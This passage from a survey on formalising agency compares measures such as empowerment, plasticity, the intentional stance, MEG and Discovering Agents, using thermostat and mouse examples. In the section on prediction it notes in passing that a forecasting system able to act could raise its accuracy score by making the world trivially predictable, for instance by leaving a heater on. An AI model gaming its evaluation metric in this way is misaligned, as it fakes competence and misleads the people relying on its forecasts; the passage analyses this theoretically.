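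An agent can have high plasticity without being sophisticated. In one of Abel and colleagues' proofs, an agent reaches maximum plasticity by copying each percept as its next action. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) reports plasticity together with a separate measure of learning, such as how far the agent's parameters have changed, because high plasticity might only show that the agent reacts to its inputs.

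Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximise empowerment and plasticity at the same time. Over the same n steps,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × min(log₂ |A|, log₂ |O|),

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and percepts. (Their printed formula counts one step fewer, which would wrongly give a limit of zero for a single step.) The proof first shows that all the information shared by the actions and the percepts divides into a part that flows from actions to percepts and a part that flows the other way. The total can't exceed what either sequence is able to hold.

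A mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever, illustrates the trade-off. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, and the rooms between have intermediate degrees of control. The mouse gets the most new information on the left and has the most influence on the right. The limit applies only when we measure both quantities over the same steps, so an agent can alternate between learning and control.

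This trade-off is a problem for their suggestion that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity. In the small room with flips, a device that picks its actions at random has 0.53 bit of empowerment per step and no plasticity. The working thermostat has 0.47 bit of plasticity but, if we consider only its own policy, no empowerment. Its past readings already determine its actions, so the actions carry no further information to later readings. A thermostat that misfires now and then has some of both, so by this definition it is an agent while the working thermostat is not.

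The reliable thermostat counts as an agent only if we use its potential empowerment, which ignores how it chooses its actions. Even then, its plasticity is zero in a room with no random disturbances. Abel and colleagues accept that plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment, reasoning that such an environment could not have behaved differently. They suggest that a version of plasticity based on an agent's memory or beliefs would avoid the problem.

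### Prediction

Another proposal is to measure intelligence by how well a system predicts. A common way to score a forecast is to give it a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the system assigned to what happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. Mahoney's compression test uses essentially this score.

Chen reviews six definitions of intelligence and thinks those based on prediction explain a great deal and could be tested in practice. But they don't adequately explain how predictions relate to behaviour and benefits. For example, a system might forecast a room's temperature perfectly but do nothing to stop the pipes from freezing. Conversely, Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment where an agent can do as well as possible without predicting anything, because it gets the maximum reward whatever it does.

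Chen therefore adds a second component, "gainability", the ability to benefit from predictions. This reintroduces a goal, because a benefit is an outcome that is better for the system than some alternative, and we can't apply his definition until we know what counts as better.

Accuracy alone, without gainability, works as a tester's standard as long as the system only makes predictions. Once the system can also act, it can improve its score by making the world easier to predict. In the larger room, a forecaster in charge of the heater could get the best accuracy score by leaving it on forever, like the stuck thermostat, and predicting "warm" every time. *Prediction and Empowerment* gives a more general case, in which the agent overwrites what it has to predict. Its final prediction is perfect, but it has learned nothing about what was there before.

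### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau proposed agents that act in order to learn about their environment. Such an agent begins with a probability for each environment that it might be in and updates these probabilities after every percept. *AIXIjs* (2017) defines the **information gain** from a percept as the resulting fall in entropy:

information gain = H(beliefs before the percept) − H(beliefs after it)

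Before acting, the agent can calculate how much information it should expect to gain. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) expresses this as the mutual information between future percepts and the unknown environment, given the agent's actions.

In the earlier coin machine example, where the chance of biased coins is one in four, the player starts with 0.81 bit of uncertainty about the coins. One round reduces this by about 0.20 bit on average, but a result of two heads raises it to nearly 1 bit, because the two kinds of coin are then almost equally likely. The expected information gain is the same whatever the player guesses, because guesses don't affect the coins. So a knowledge-seeking player has no reason to prefer a guess that wins money to one that loses.

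*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An *entropy-seeking* agent looks for percepts that it considers improbable, while an *information-seeking* agent looks for percepts that change its beliefs. Once the player is certain that the coins are fair, each round still has 1.5 bits of entropy but no longer changes the player's beliefs. An entropy-seeking agent would keep watching the tosses forever, as it would any other source of noise, but an information-seeking agent would gain nothing by watching. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions that it did not take.

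*AIXIjs* lists as an advantage of knowledge-seeking agents that they don't depend on arbitrary rewards. It argues that knowledge is an objective quantity once we have chosen a set of possible environments and their initial probabilities. These agents need no reward signal, but they still have a goal, so they fit the goal-based account of agency well. *AIXIjs* classes them as "utility agents", with a utility function that scores what they learn. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents as versions of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical reward-maximising agent, with a different utility function.

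We could still use information gain as a measure without requiring the agent to seek it. But this measure weights all information equally, so a bit about the coins in a machine counts as much as a bit about whether the house is on fire. To value one above the other, we need to know what someone wants to do with the information.

### Detecting agency from information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for agency in how a system transforms its inputs. They consider behaviour a poor guide, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour and because circumstances can hide an ability. The best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck. They divide systems into three classes, where I(t) is the input at time t, R(t) is the output and ε(t) is random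 noise:

- **Class I** systems have no memory. The output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). Apart from the noise, we could work out the input from the output.
- **Class II** systems can have memory and can change the input in ways that we can't undo, but the transformation T is fixed: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- **Class III** systems have a transformation that itself changes as a result of the system's own activity.

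Kagan and colleagues argue that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that not every Class III system is one. This excludes all three thermostats, though it is less clear which class they belong to. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. By the formulas, even the simplest thermostat seems to belong in Class II, because it sends "heat" at both 10 and 15 °C and nobody can recover the temperature from that signal.

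The boundary between Classes II and III matters more, since it determines which systems might be agents. A program that adjusts its own parameters as it learns appears to be in Class III. But if we describe it as a controller whose belief state includes the parameters, the functions "remember" and "command" never change, and the program looks like a Class II system with a large memory. Its class depends on which parts of the mechanism we call its state and which we call its rule. Kagan and colleagues make this choice when they classify a thermostat that adjusts its own threshold as Class I.

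None of the three class definitions includes a goal, and Kagan and colleagues distinguish the adaptivity of Class III from learning that aims at a goal or reward. This may be why they can offer only a necessary condition. A system whose rules drifted in response to its own past activity, without getting better at anything, would also be in Class III. To tell this drift from improvement, we would have to know what the changes were supposed to achieve.

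## Goals attributed because they explain behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to find out what a system is trying to achieve without looking inside it. We suppose it has certain beliefs and desires, work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and check whether the system does it. Dennett calls this the **intentional stance**. In the **physical stance**, we instead predict the system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

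*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system, which covers anything we can predict "usefully and voluminously" by treating it as having goals. On this view, being predictable in this way is enough for a system to have a goal.

Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone, which follows a parabola. Newton's laws are more useful here than saying that the stone wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why it takes that path and not another. A thermostat is on a "knife edge", because the mechanical description ("start heating if the temperature is below the setting") and the goal ("keep the temperature near the setting") are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well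 without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

These judgements depend on what makes a description useful, which Dennett explains only informally. Without an exact standard, the intentional stance applies to far too much.

### A goal for every policy

If we allow any utility function at all, every deterministic policy has a goal that it achieves perfectly. Take a deterministic policy π and score each history h as follows:

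u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π chooses  
u(h) = 0 otherwise

A system that follows π gets a utility of 1 in every environment. No policy can get more, so π always maximises u. A policy with any chance of acting differently from π gets less than 1 on average. So π is the only optimal policy, apart from policies that differ from it only after histories that never happen.

The proof works for all three thermostats. For the one stuck on "heat", u gives 1 to any history in which every action is "heat". The proof also works for the rock on a slope, whose goal is to move exactly as the laws of mechanics make it move. These goals are empty, because we can't write down u until we know π, so u can't help us predict anything.

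In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a similar result with a different kind of goal. They call a policy optimal if it maximises the probability that some success event happens at least once. For any deterministic policy, they construct an environment in which success remains possible only while the system acts exactly as that policy would. Any other action leads to "doom", where success never happens.

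The policy is uniquely optimal only if the environment meets two further conditions. Every percept must have some chance of occurring, because otherwise some of the policy's responses would never be tested. It must also never be certain that success has already happened, because the system's later actions would then make no difference to its chance of success. An environment meets both conditions if it picks percepts at random and grants success with probability 1/2 at each step until the system first deviates from the policy.

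Unlike a deterministic policy, a randomised policy can never be the only best policy for a goal, though it can tie for best. Suppose a faulty thermostat responds to a cold reading with "heat" 90% of the time and "off" 10% of the time. Its expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes. An average can't be higher than all the numbers that go into it, so at least one of those deterministic policies does as well or better. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the policies that can be uniquely optimal for some goal are exactly the deterministic ones.

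Every policy, randomised or not, is optimal for a constant utility function, which gives all histories the same score. Like u, this goal is useless for predicting behaviour, because it fits every possible action equally well.

Randomised policies can be uniquely best when the system's memory is limited, as in the problem of the absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver gets home only by going straight on at the first junction and turning at the second, but the two look identical and the driver can't remember having passed one. Always turning fails, and so does always going straight on. If the driver turns with probability p at each junction, the chance of getting home is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, so the driver does best by tossing a fair coin at each junction, which succeeds one time in four. The averaging argument fails here because the coin mixes plans that include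 the correct route, which the driver can't choose directly.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) call the result for deterministic policies "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" in their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Any deterministic behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal, so being optimal for some goal does not distinguish systems that have goals from systems that don't. To exclude empty goals, a definition has to restrict which goals count, penalise complicated ones, or depend on more than behaviour.

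### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues charge a price when they compare their two descriptions of a system, as a *device* that follows some rule or as an *agent* that chooses actions to serve some goal. Given the history h, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | h) = M_g(h) / (M_g(h) + M_d(h)).

Here M_g(h) is the probability of the system's actions, given its percepts, if it is an agent, and M_d(h) is the same probability if it is a device. The formula starts by giving the two descriptions equal probability. M_g is a weighted average over many possible goals, and M_d over many possible rules, so a description with thousands of variants gains little if only one of them fits.

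The agents in this calculation can make mistakes. At each step, an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε, Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. If there are two actions and exactly one is best at each step, the probability of a particular sequence of T actions, k of which are best, comes out as

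1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T. A system that takes the best action in nine steps out of ten gets 1/(11 × 10) = 1/110. Guessing at random would give the same sequence a probability of only 1/1,024.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon, with equal weight. The candidate devices responded only to what was in the next cell and to their own last move. This makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The experimenters chose the triangle's path themselves and then calculated the two probabilities:

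| Path | Device: −ln M_d | Agent: −ln M_g | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | close to 0 |
| Turning whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | close to 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | close to 1 |
| Toward one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | close to 1 |
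| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better prediction. For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means the agent description made the path about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable as the device description did. Even the slow route to the blue balloon counted as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple reactions would have led there.

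The result for the triangle that changed direction depended on the goals that Orseau and colleagues allowed. The figure in the table, 30.30, comes from a version in which an agent can occasionally switch goals. When they required a single goal throughout, the agent's figure rose to 92.14, and the device description became the better explanation. The four candidate goals also didn't include avoiding walls, though someone watching the triangle turn at each wall might say that it wants to do so.

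Neither description explained the random path. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than both. The formula still returned 0.92 for "device" because it assumes one of the two descriptions is right.

These formulas also show why the thermostat is a borderline case. Suppose we watch the working thermostat through ten cold readings and ten warm ones. A device description that learns a separate response to each reading gives the thermostat's actions a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. If the only candidate goal is to keep the room near 20 °C, and the thermostat always takes the best action for it, the agent description gives the same actions a probability of 1/21, so the thermostat is an agent with probability 0.85. If we add nine goals of equal weight that its actions serve no better than chance, the agent description gives the actions a probability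 of only about 1/210, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent drops to 0.37.

The reversed thermostat gets the same figures because the average over ε includes agents that nearly always take the wrong action, and the reversed thermostat fits the goal of 20 °C perfectly if ε is 1. Limiting ε to values below 1/2 would fix this, and the reversed thermostat would then need a different goal, such as keeping the room away from 20 °C. The thermostat stuck on "heat" takes the right action half the time. If 20 °C is the only candidate goal, the probability that it's an agent is about 0.00003, but the probability is much higher if we add the goal of making the room as hot as possible. Like the falling stone, the rock is a device because a goal such as reaching the bottom adds little to what the laws of mechanics already explain.

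The observer therefore has to supply a list of goals, a list of devices and a weight for each. To avoid choosing the lists by hand, Orseau and colleagues suggest including everything a computer program can describe. Each device or utility function gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest program. This deals with both kinds of empty goal. A utility function that copies the policy needs a program about as long as the policy's, so it has no advantage over the device description. A constant utility function has a very short program, but it makes every action equally probable and so predicts no better than chance.

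With these weights, however, the evidence for agency can never grow beyond a fixed limit. A device's program can include a general procedure for working out the best action for a goal, followed by the goal itself. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the fixed length of the procedure. Orseau and colleagues consider weights that also penalise programs for running time, which makes such devices much less probable. But the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so almost anything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty for utility functions, such as 2^−2ℓ. They offer no independent argument for this figure, which could determine whether a borderline case like the thermostat counts as an agent.

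McGregor and colleagues say that their theorem casts doubt on whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Orseau and colleagues accept that we can describe every physical system either way and ask only which description makes more sense to an observer with particular background knowledge. The theorem does show that the answer must come from the weights, because behaviour alone is compatible with both descriptions.

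### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

We could check whether a system's internal states work like beliefs, rather than compare predictions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) takes this approach for machines whose output depends only on their present internal state, and whose next state depends on the present state and the input, possibly with some randomness.

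The observer supplies a POMDP, with all its probabilities and rewards. The observer also assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine, in the form of a probability for every hidden state. The machine counts as solving the POMDP if it meets two conditions:

- When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state is the one that Bayes' theorem gives, starting from the previous belief.
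- In every internal state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

For Biehl and Virgo, an agent is a machine together with an interpretation of this kind. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. The POMDP doesn't have to match the machine's real surroundings, because a machine can update consistently on a false model of the world.

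Their example uses a POMDP that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0, so the machine outputs 1. In the POMDP, this action leaves the two hidden states equally likely. The machine then receives input 1, which has a probability of 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of hidden state 1 is now

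(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.25.

The machine's own rule for this input replaces m with 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2, which is also 0.25 when m is 0. The rule contains no explicit probabilities, but it always agrees with Bayes' theorem. Biehl and Virgo built this machine from Sondik's solution, so it proves that such machines exist, but we can't infer from it how many ordinary systems are like it.

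In this framework, a thermostat's output can't depend directly on its input, so it needs two internal states, one for each reading. We can interpret the working thermostat as believing that the room is cold or warm, and as solving a POMDP that rewards heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone. The reversed thermostat solves a POMDP with the opposite rewards, and the one stuck on solves a POMDP that rewards heating at all times.

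We can find a POMDP for any deterministic machine of this kind. We let the hidden state be an exact copy of the machine's internal state, choose the inputs at random, and reward whatever output the machine gives in that state. Each internal state then represents complete certainty about the hidden state, the beliefs are always right, and the output is always the best one. If we model the rock as a machine whose internal state is its position and velocity, the rock "believes" that it is where it is and "wants" to move as it does. The goals we attribute to it are again empty, and so are the beliefs.

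The conditions are much stricter if the observer must use a particular POMDP. Suppose the POMDP describes a room that the thermostat senses perfectly, with rewards for heating it when cold and leaving it alone when warm. The working thermostat passes, and the reversed and stuck ones fail. But if the sensor is wrong one time in ten and the room's temperature rarely changes, several cold readings in a row should produce more confidence that the room is cold than a single one. The thermostat has only one internal state for both cases, so even the working one fails, although it may keep the room fairly comfortable. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they allow only exact Bayesian updating.

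McGregor and colleagues drop the requirement on internal states and return to outward behaviour. They combine belief and desire in a single object, a *teleo-environment*, which consists of the environment that an observer supposes the system believes it is in and a success signal that the system can't perceive. The observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system whenever the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success.

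In this framework, several different attributions can fit the same system. We could say that the reversed thermostat wants a cold room to get colder, or that it wants the room to be at 20 °C but believes that "heat" cools the room and "off" warms it. McGregor and colleagues see this as a strength of their approach, because it captures the idea that an observer chooses how to apply the intentional stance.

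The combined states also have to change sensibly over time. If a policy is optimal for one teleo-environment, it remains optimal after each step for an updated version. The correct update uses the latest action and percept, as Bayes' theorem requires, and, less obviously, assumes that success hasn't happened yet.

Suppose a system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to situation X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise, it leads to situation Y, where only action B brings success. The system can't tell X from Y. X is much more likely, but a second success is worth nothing, so the system should choose B, as it would if it knew that the first step had failed. An observer who prefers ordinary Bayesian updating can instead attribute a goal that allows success only once, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Neither ordinary updating nor updating as if earlier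 steps had failed works for every system with limited memory.

The rock and all the thermostats have attributions of this kind. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a "crucial" part of Dennett's idea, which is that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than others. We can use the framework to show that an attribution is consistent, but not that it is better than the "doom" attribution. They suspect the answer is *bounded rationality*, which means comparing a system only with others that have the same limits on memory or computation.

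### Measuring how much a goal helps prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much a utility function helps us predict a system's behaviour.

A utility function doesn't predict anything until we say how well the system pursues it. For every achievable level of expected utility, they therefore take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This gives a range of predictions, from a system that does as badly as possible to one that does perfectly, with no assumptions about the system except how well it does. They then keep whichever prediction q fits best and compare it with random guessing:

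MEG = max over q of E[Σ (ln q(D) − ln(1/|D|))]

The sum is over the system's decisions D. The probability q(D) may depend on what the system perceives when it makes decision D, and |D| is the number of options it has. The expectation is over the system's actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese either on its left or on its right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average score of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing scores ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, or ln 2, which is the most that a choice between two options allows. (These figures use natural logarithms, and 0.69 is the same amount as 1 bit.)

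A constant utility function always scores zero, because every policy achieves the same utility and the most random of them is guessing. The measure is also zero if the system can't influence what the utility function depends on, so the mouse can't be goal-directed toward tomorrow's weather. Multiplying a utility function by two doesn't change the score, which is right because the units of utility are arbitrary.

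The utility function from the triviality proof remains a problem because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility can depend on the policy's own actions. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward chosen variables other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. If nobody knows the system's utility function, the observer can search through a set of candidates and keep the highest score. To use this measure, the observer must specify the decisions, the outcomes that might matter and a set of utility functions over those outcomes, and must be able to try out different policies in the environment.

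The thermostat example has the same structure as the mouse example. Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, the thermostat makes a single decision, and the utility is for moving the room toward 20 °C. The working thermostat scores 0.69. The stuck one moves the room the right way half the time, which is no better than guessing, so it scores zero. If the utility is instead for a warmer room, the stuck thermostat scores 0.69 and the working one scores zero.

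The reversed thermostat also scores 0.69 for the goal of 20 °C, because under this measure a policy that always fails is as goal-directed as one that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They add that anyone who disagrees can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than random. The reversed thermostat would then score −0.69, which would distinguish it from the working one.

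The rock's score depends on how the observer describes it. If we treat its movement as a decision between going uphill and going downhill, and its later height as the outcome, it always makes the best choice for getting lower and scores 0.69. If we describe it as having only one option, the maximum score is ln 1 = 0. The measure doesn't determine which description is right, because the options are part of what the observer must supply.

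MacDermott and colleagues experimented with a four-by-ten grid that has a cliff along the top edge. The agent starts in one top corner and tries to reach the other, while wind pushes it an extra square toward the cliff 30% of the time. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell toward zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the true reward also fell, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal.

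When they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed higher. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one did. The search may therefore find a narrower goal than the one the designers gave the agent. It may also identify a means as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system appears at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate outcome as toward the distant one. For example, a thermostat that affects people's comfort only through the temperature will appear at least as goal-directed toward temperature as toward comfort.

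The score also depends on which situations the system meets. In a room that never gets above 19 °C, the working and stuck thermostats behave identically, so they get the same score for every goal. Checking how a system's behaviour would change after an intervention, as *Discovering Agents* does, might reveal the difference. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading MEG as a measure of the evidence the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't prove a system has no goal.

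### Useful description and real agency

These methods all treat attributing goals to a system as a way of describing it. One might object that a useful description doesn't make something an agent. Sailors can navigate by treating the Earth as the fixed centre of a rotating sky, even though it isn't. In List's version of the objection, Dennett's definition makes agency seem to exist only "in the eye of the beholder", since it counts a system as an agent whenever an interpreter can predict the system's behaviour by treating it as one.

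List replies that the success of an intentional explanation is evidence that a system is an agent, not what makes it one. Similarly, physicists infer that gravity is real because it explains how bodies move, but its explanatory success isn't what makes it real. The evidence for agency is strongest when we can't explain the system well without attributing goals to it.

A correct description of a system as a mechanism doesn't make a higher-level description in terms of goals false, or show that it is only a convenient shorthand. List points out that people are also physical systems, in which neurons fire and chemicals react. Describing them at that level is right for some medical purposes, but we need beliefs and desires to explain why people vote as they do or turn up for work.

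This answers the argument that no mechanism can be an agent, but it doesn't show that any particular mechanism is one. A rule explains the thermostat's behaviour about as well as a goal does, so on List's view we have only weak evidence of agency. We have better evidence for a strong chess program, because its goal of winning explains moves that would otherwise need a very long mechanical account.

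If we treat prediction as evidence, it can also mislead us. List defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Suppose a table of replies copies a chess player's policy exactly. The goal of winning predicts the table's moves as well as the player's, so Dennett's definition counts both as intentional systems. List can say the table merely looks like an agent, provided its entries don't amount to beliefs and desires. To defend that verdict, he would need an account of which internal states count as beliefs and desires. Biehl and Virgo's consistency conditions can't serve as that account because they are too easy to satisfy.

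McGregor and colleagues study what it means for a system to behave *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether "true" agency requires something more. Even people who deny that thermostats are agents often concede that they behave like agents in some ways, and a theory can define that resemblance precisely without establishing whether thermostats are agents.

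## Goals as causes, and whether agency depends on the observer

Under the intentional stance, attributing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that the goal predicts the system's behaviour. Other theorists treat a goal as a fact about how the system works, which an observer could get wrong even while predicting its behaviour perfectly. Their accounts of what makes a goal real range from a feedback loop to the chemistry that keeps a bacterium alive.

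### Purpose as feedback

In 1943, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour that uses **negative feedback**, where signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way. A torpedo that homes in on a ship uses feedback, but a frog that snaps at a fly does not, because the movement is over before the frog can correct it.

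Suppose a heater's power depends on how far the room is from 20 °C, so that each step removes a fraction k of the error e:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) eₜ

If k is 0.5 and the room starts 4 degrees too cold, the error shrinks from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5. If someone reverses the wiring, k becomes −0.5 and the error grows from 4 to 6, 9 and 13.5. The room settles at 20 °C with the working thermostat and moves further and further from it with the reversed one, so feedback distinguishes the two without anyone having to say which temperature is desirable. A thermostat stuck on "heat" gets no feedback.

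The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that almost anything would count as purposeful. A stone that rolls downhill also ends up in a definite relation to the bottom of the hill. Requiring feedback still doesn't exclude enough. A cup of coffee in a 20 °C room cools according to the same equation as the heated room, with k depending on the cup, but nobody thinks the coffee is trying to reach 20 °C. We could reply that the thermostat, unlike the coffee, has a sensor that detects the error and a switch that responds to it. But we would then have to define "sensor", which the perception-action account had trouble doing.

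Feedback from a goal also requires the goal to exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse to send it any signals.

Another difficulty is that the feedback is a property of the whole loop, not of the thermostat. If someone converts the heater into a cooler without changing either thermostat, the working thermostat drives the room away from 20 °C and the reversed one holds it there.

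### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

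The rock is a problem for methods that use only a system's actual behavior, such as Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. *Discovering Agents* argues that such a method could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because its effect on the water is just what an agent might have aimed for. The comparison also has little evidence to use when a system makes a single choice between two options, since any rule for that choice is already very short.

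The main example in the paper is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and decides to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

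A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.70. The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best move changes whenever p or q alone crosses one half:

| Situation | p | q | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
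| Mouse usually slips | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, so the graph here is D → X → U. A **mechanised causal graph** adds a second variable for each of these three, called its mechanism, which describes how the original variable gets its value. The mechanism for X is p, the mechanism for U is q, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule. To find agents, one looks for certain arrows between mechanisms.

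For this to work, the experimenter has to change p or q in a way the mouse can learn about. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and can revise its rule only between rounds. Moving the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has settled on a rule, changes only that round's outcome. Moving it in most rounds changes the mechanism and gives the mouse a chance to adapt.

The discovery procedure then has four steps:

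1. Take each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it ever does, draw an arrow. The mouse's rule responds to both p and q, but the ice and the cheese don't respond to the mouse's rule.
2. Test whether each variable matters for its own sake, by cutting it off from everything it affects. If cheese arrives 90% of the time wherever the mouse lands, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the floor is, so its position was only a means. U affects nothing else in the graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the rule still responds to q.
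3. Test whether the rule responds because of what the decision brings about, by cutting the decision off from its effects. If the mouse lands on a random square whatever it chooses, it no longer has a reason to adapt when the cheese moves.
4. Call an arrow *terminal* if the response survives step 2 and disappears in step 3. Label the variable whose mechanism is at the start of the arrow a utility and the one at the end a decision, and assign both to the same agent.

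Only the arrow from q to the mouse's rule is terminal, so the procedure finds one agent, which chooses D for the sake of U.

In this graph, the goal is a cause of the behaviour in the sense that the arrow between mechanisms runs from the cheese to the decision rule. The decision affects the cheese in the opposite direction, through D → X → U. The mouse can learn from earlier rounds where the cheese usually is, so this doesn't require the future to influence the past.

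*Discovering Agents* proves that the procedure recovers the correct graph, assuming that agents always choose the best available policy and break ties the same way each time. A real mouse might keep heading for the cheese out of habit even when its choices made no difference, and step 3 would then exclude it. The proof also assumes that only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them. This takes for granted that whatever adapts in this way is an agent's decision, so the proof can't support the definition itself.

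The paper gives cases in which the procedure fails because another assumption does not hold. If a person and a robot have the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. It also fails to detect an agent whose decision can affect its own utility only by changing the policy someone else chooses.

### The thermostat and its designer

According to *Discovering Agents*, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, an existing thermostat still sends "heat" when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would probably have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in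 a different environment, but a trained policy that no longer changes generally isn't one.

A thermostat could pass the test without its designers if it tried both actions, recorded which one brought the room closer to 20 °C, and then used that one. It would switch actions after the conversion. But as with any learner, its policy over whole histories never changes. The thermostat, like the mouse, adapts only if we divide its history into rounds and use "policy" for the rule it follows within a round. A complete table of replies could also pass if it copied a player who learns, because it would list what that player does in the histories where the rules have changed.

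Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this definition and also require an agent to represent how its actions are related to outcomes. They treat this *functional agency* as a matter of degree, but they exclude the thermostat altogether because, although it responds to temperature, it has no model of how heating works and its thresholds are fixed. They note that functional agency is independence in choosing means, so a system can have it even when somebody else supplies the goal.

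### Norms that belong to the system

Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent must also have goals or norms of its own. They derive three conditions from the ordinary idea of something that acts by itself, for a purpose, in an environment.

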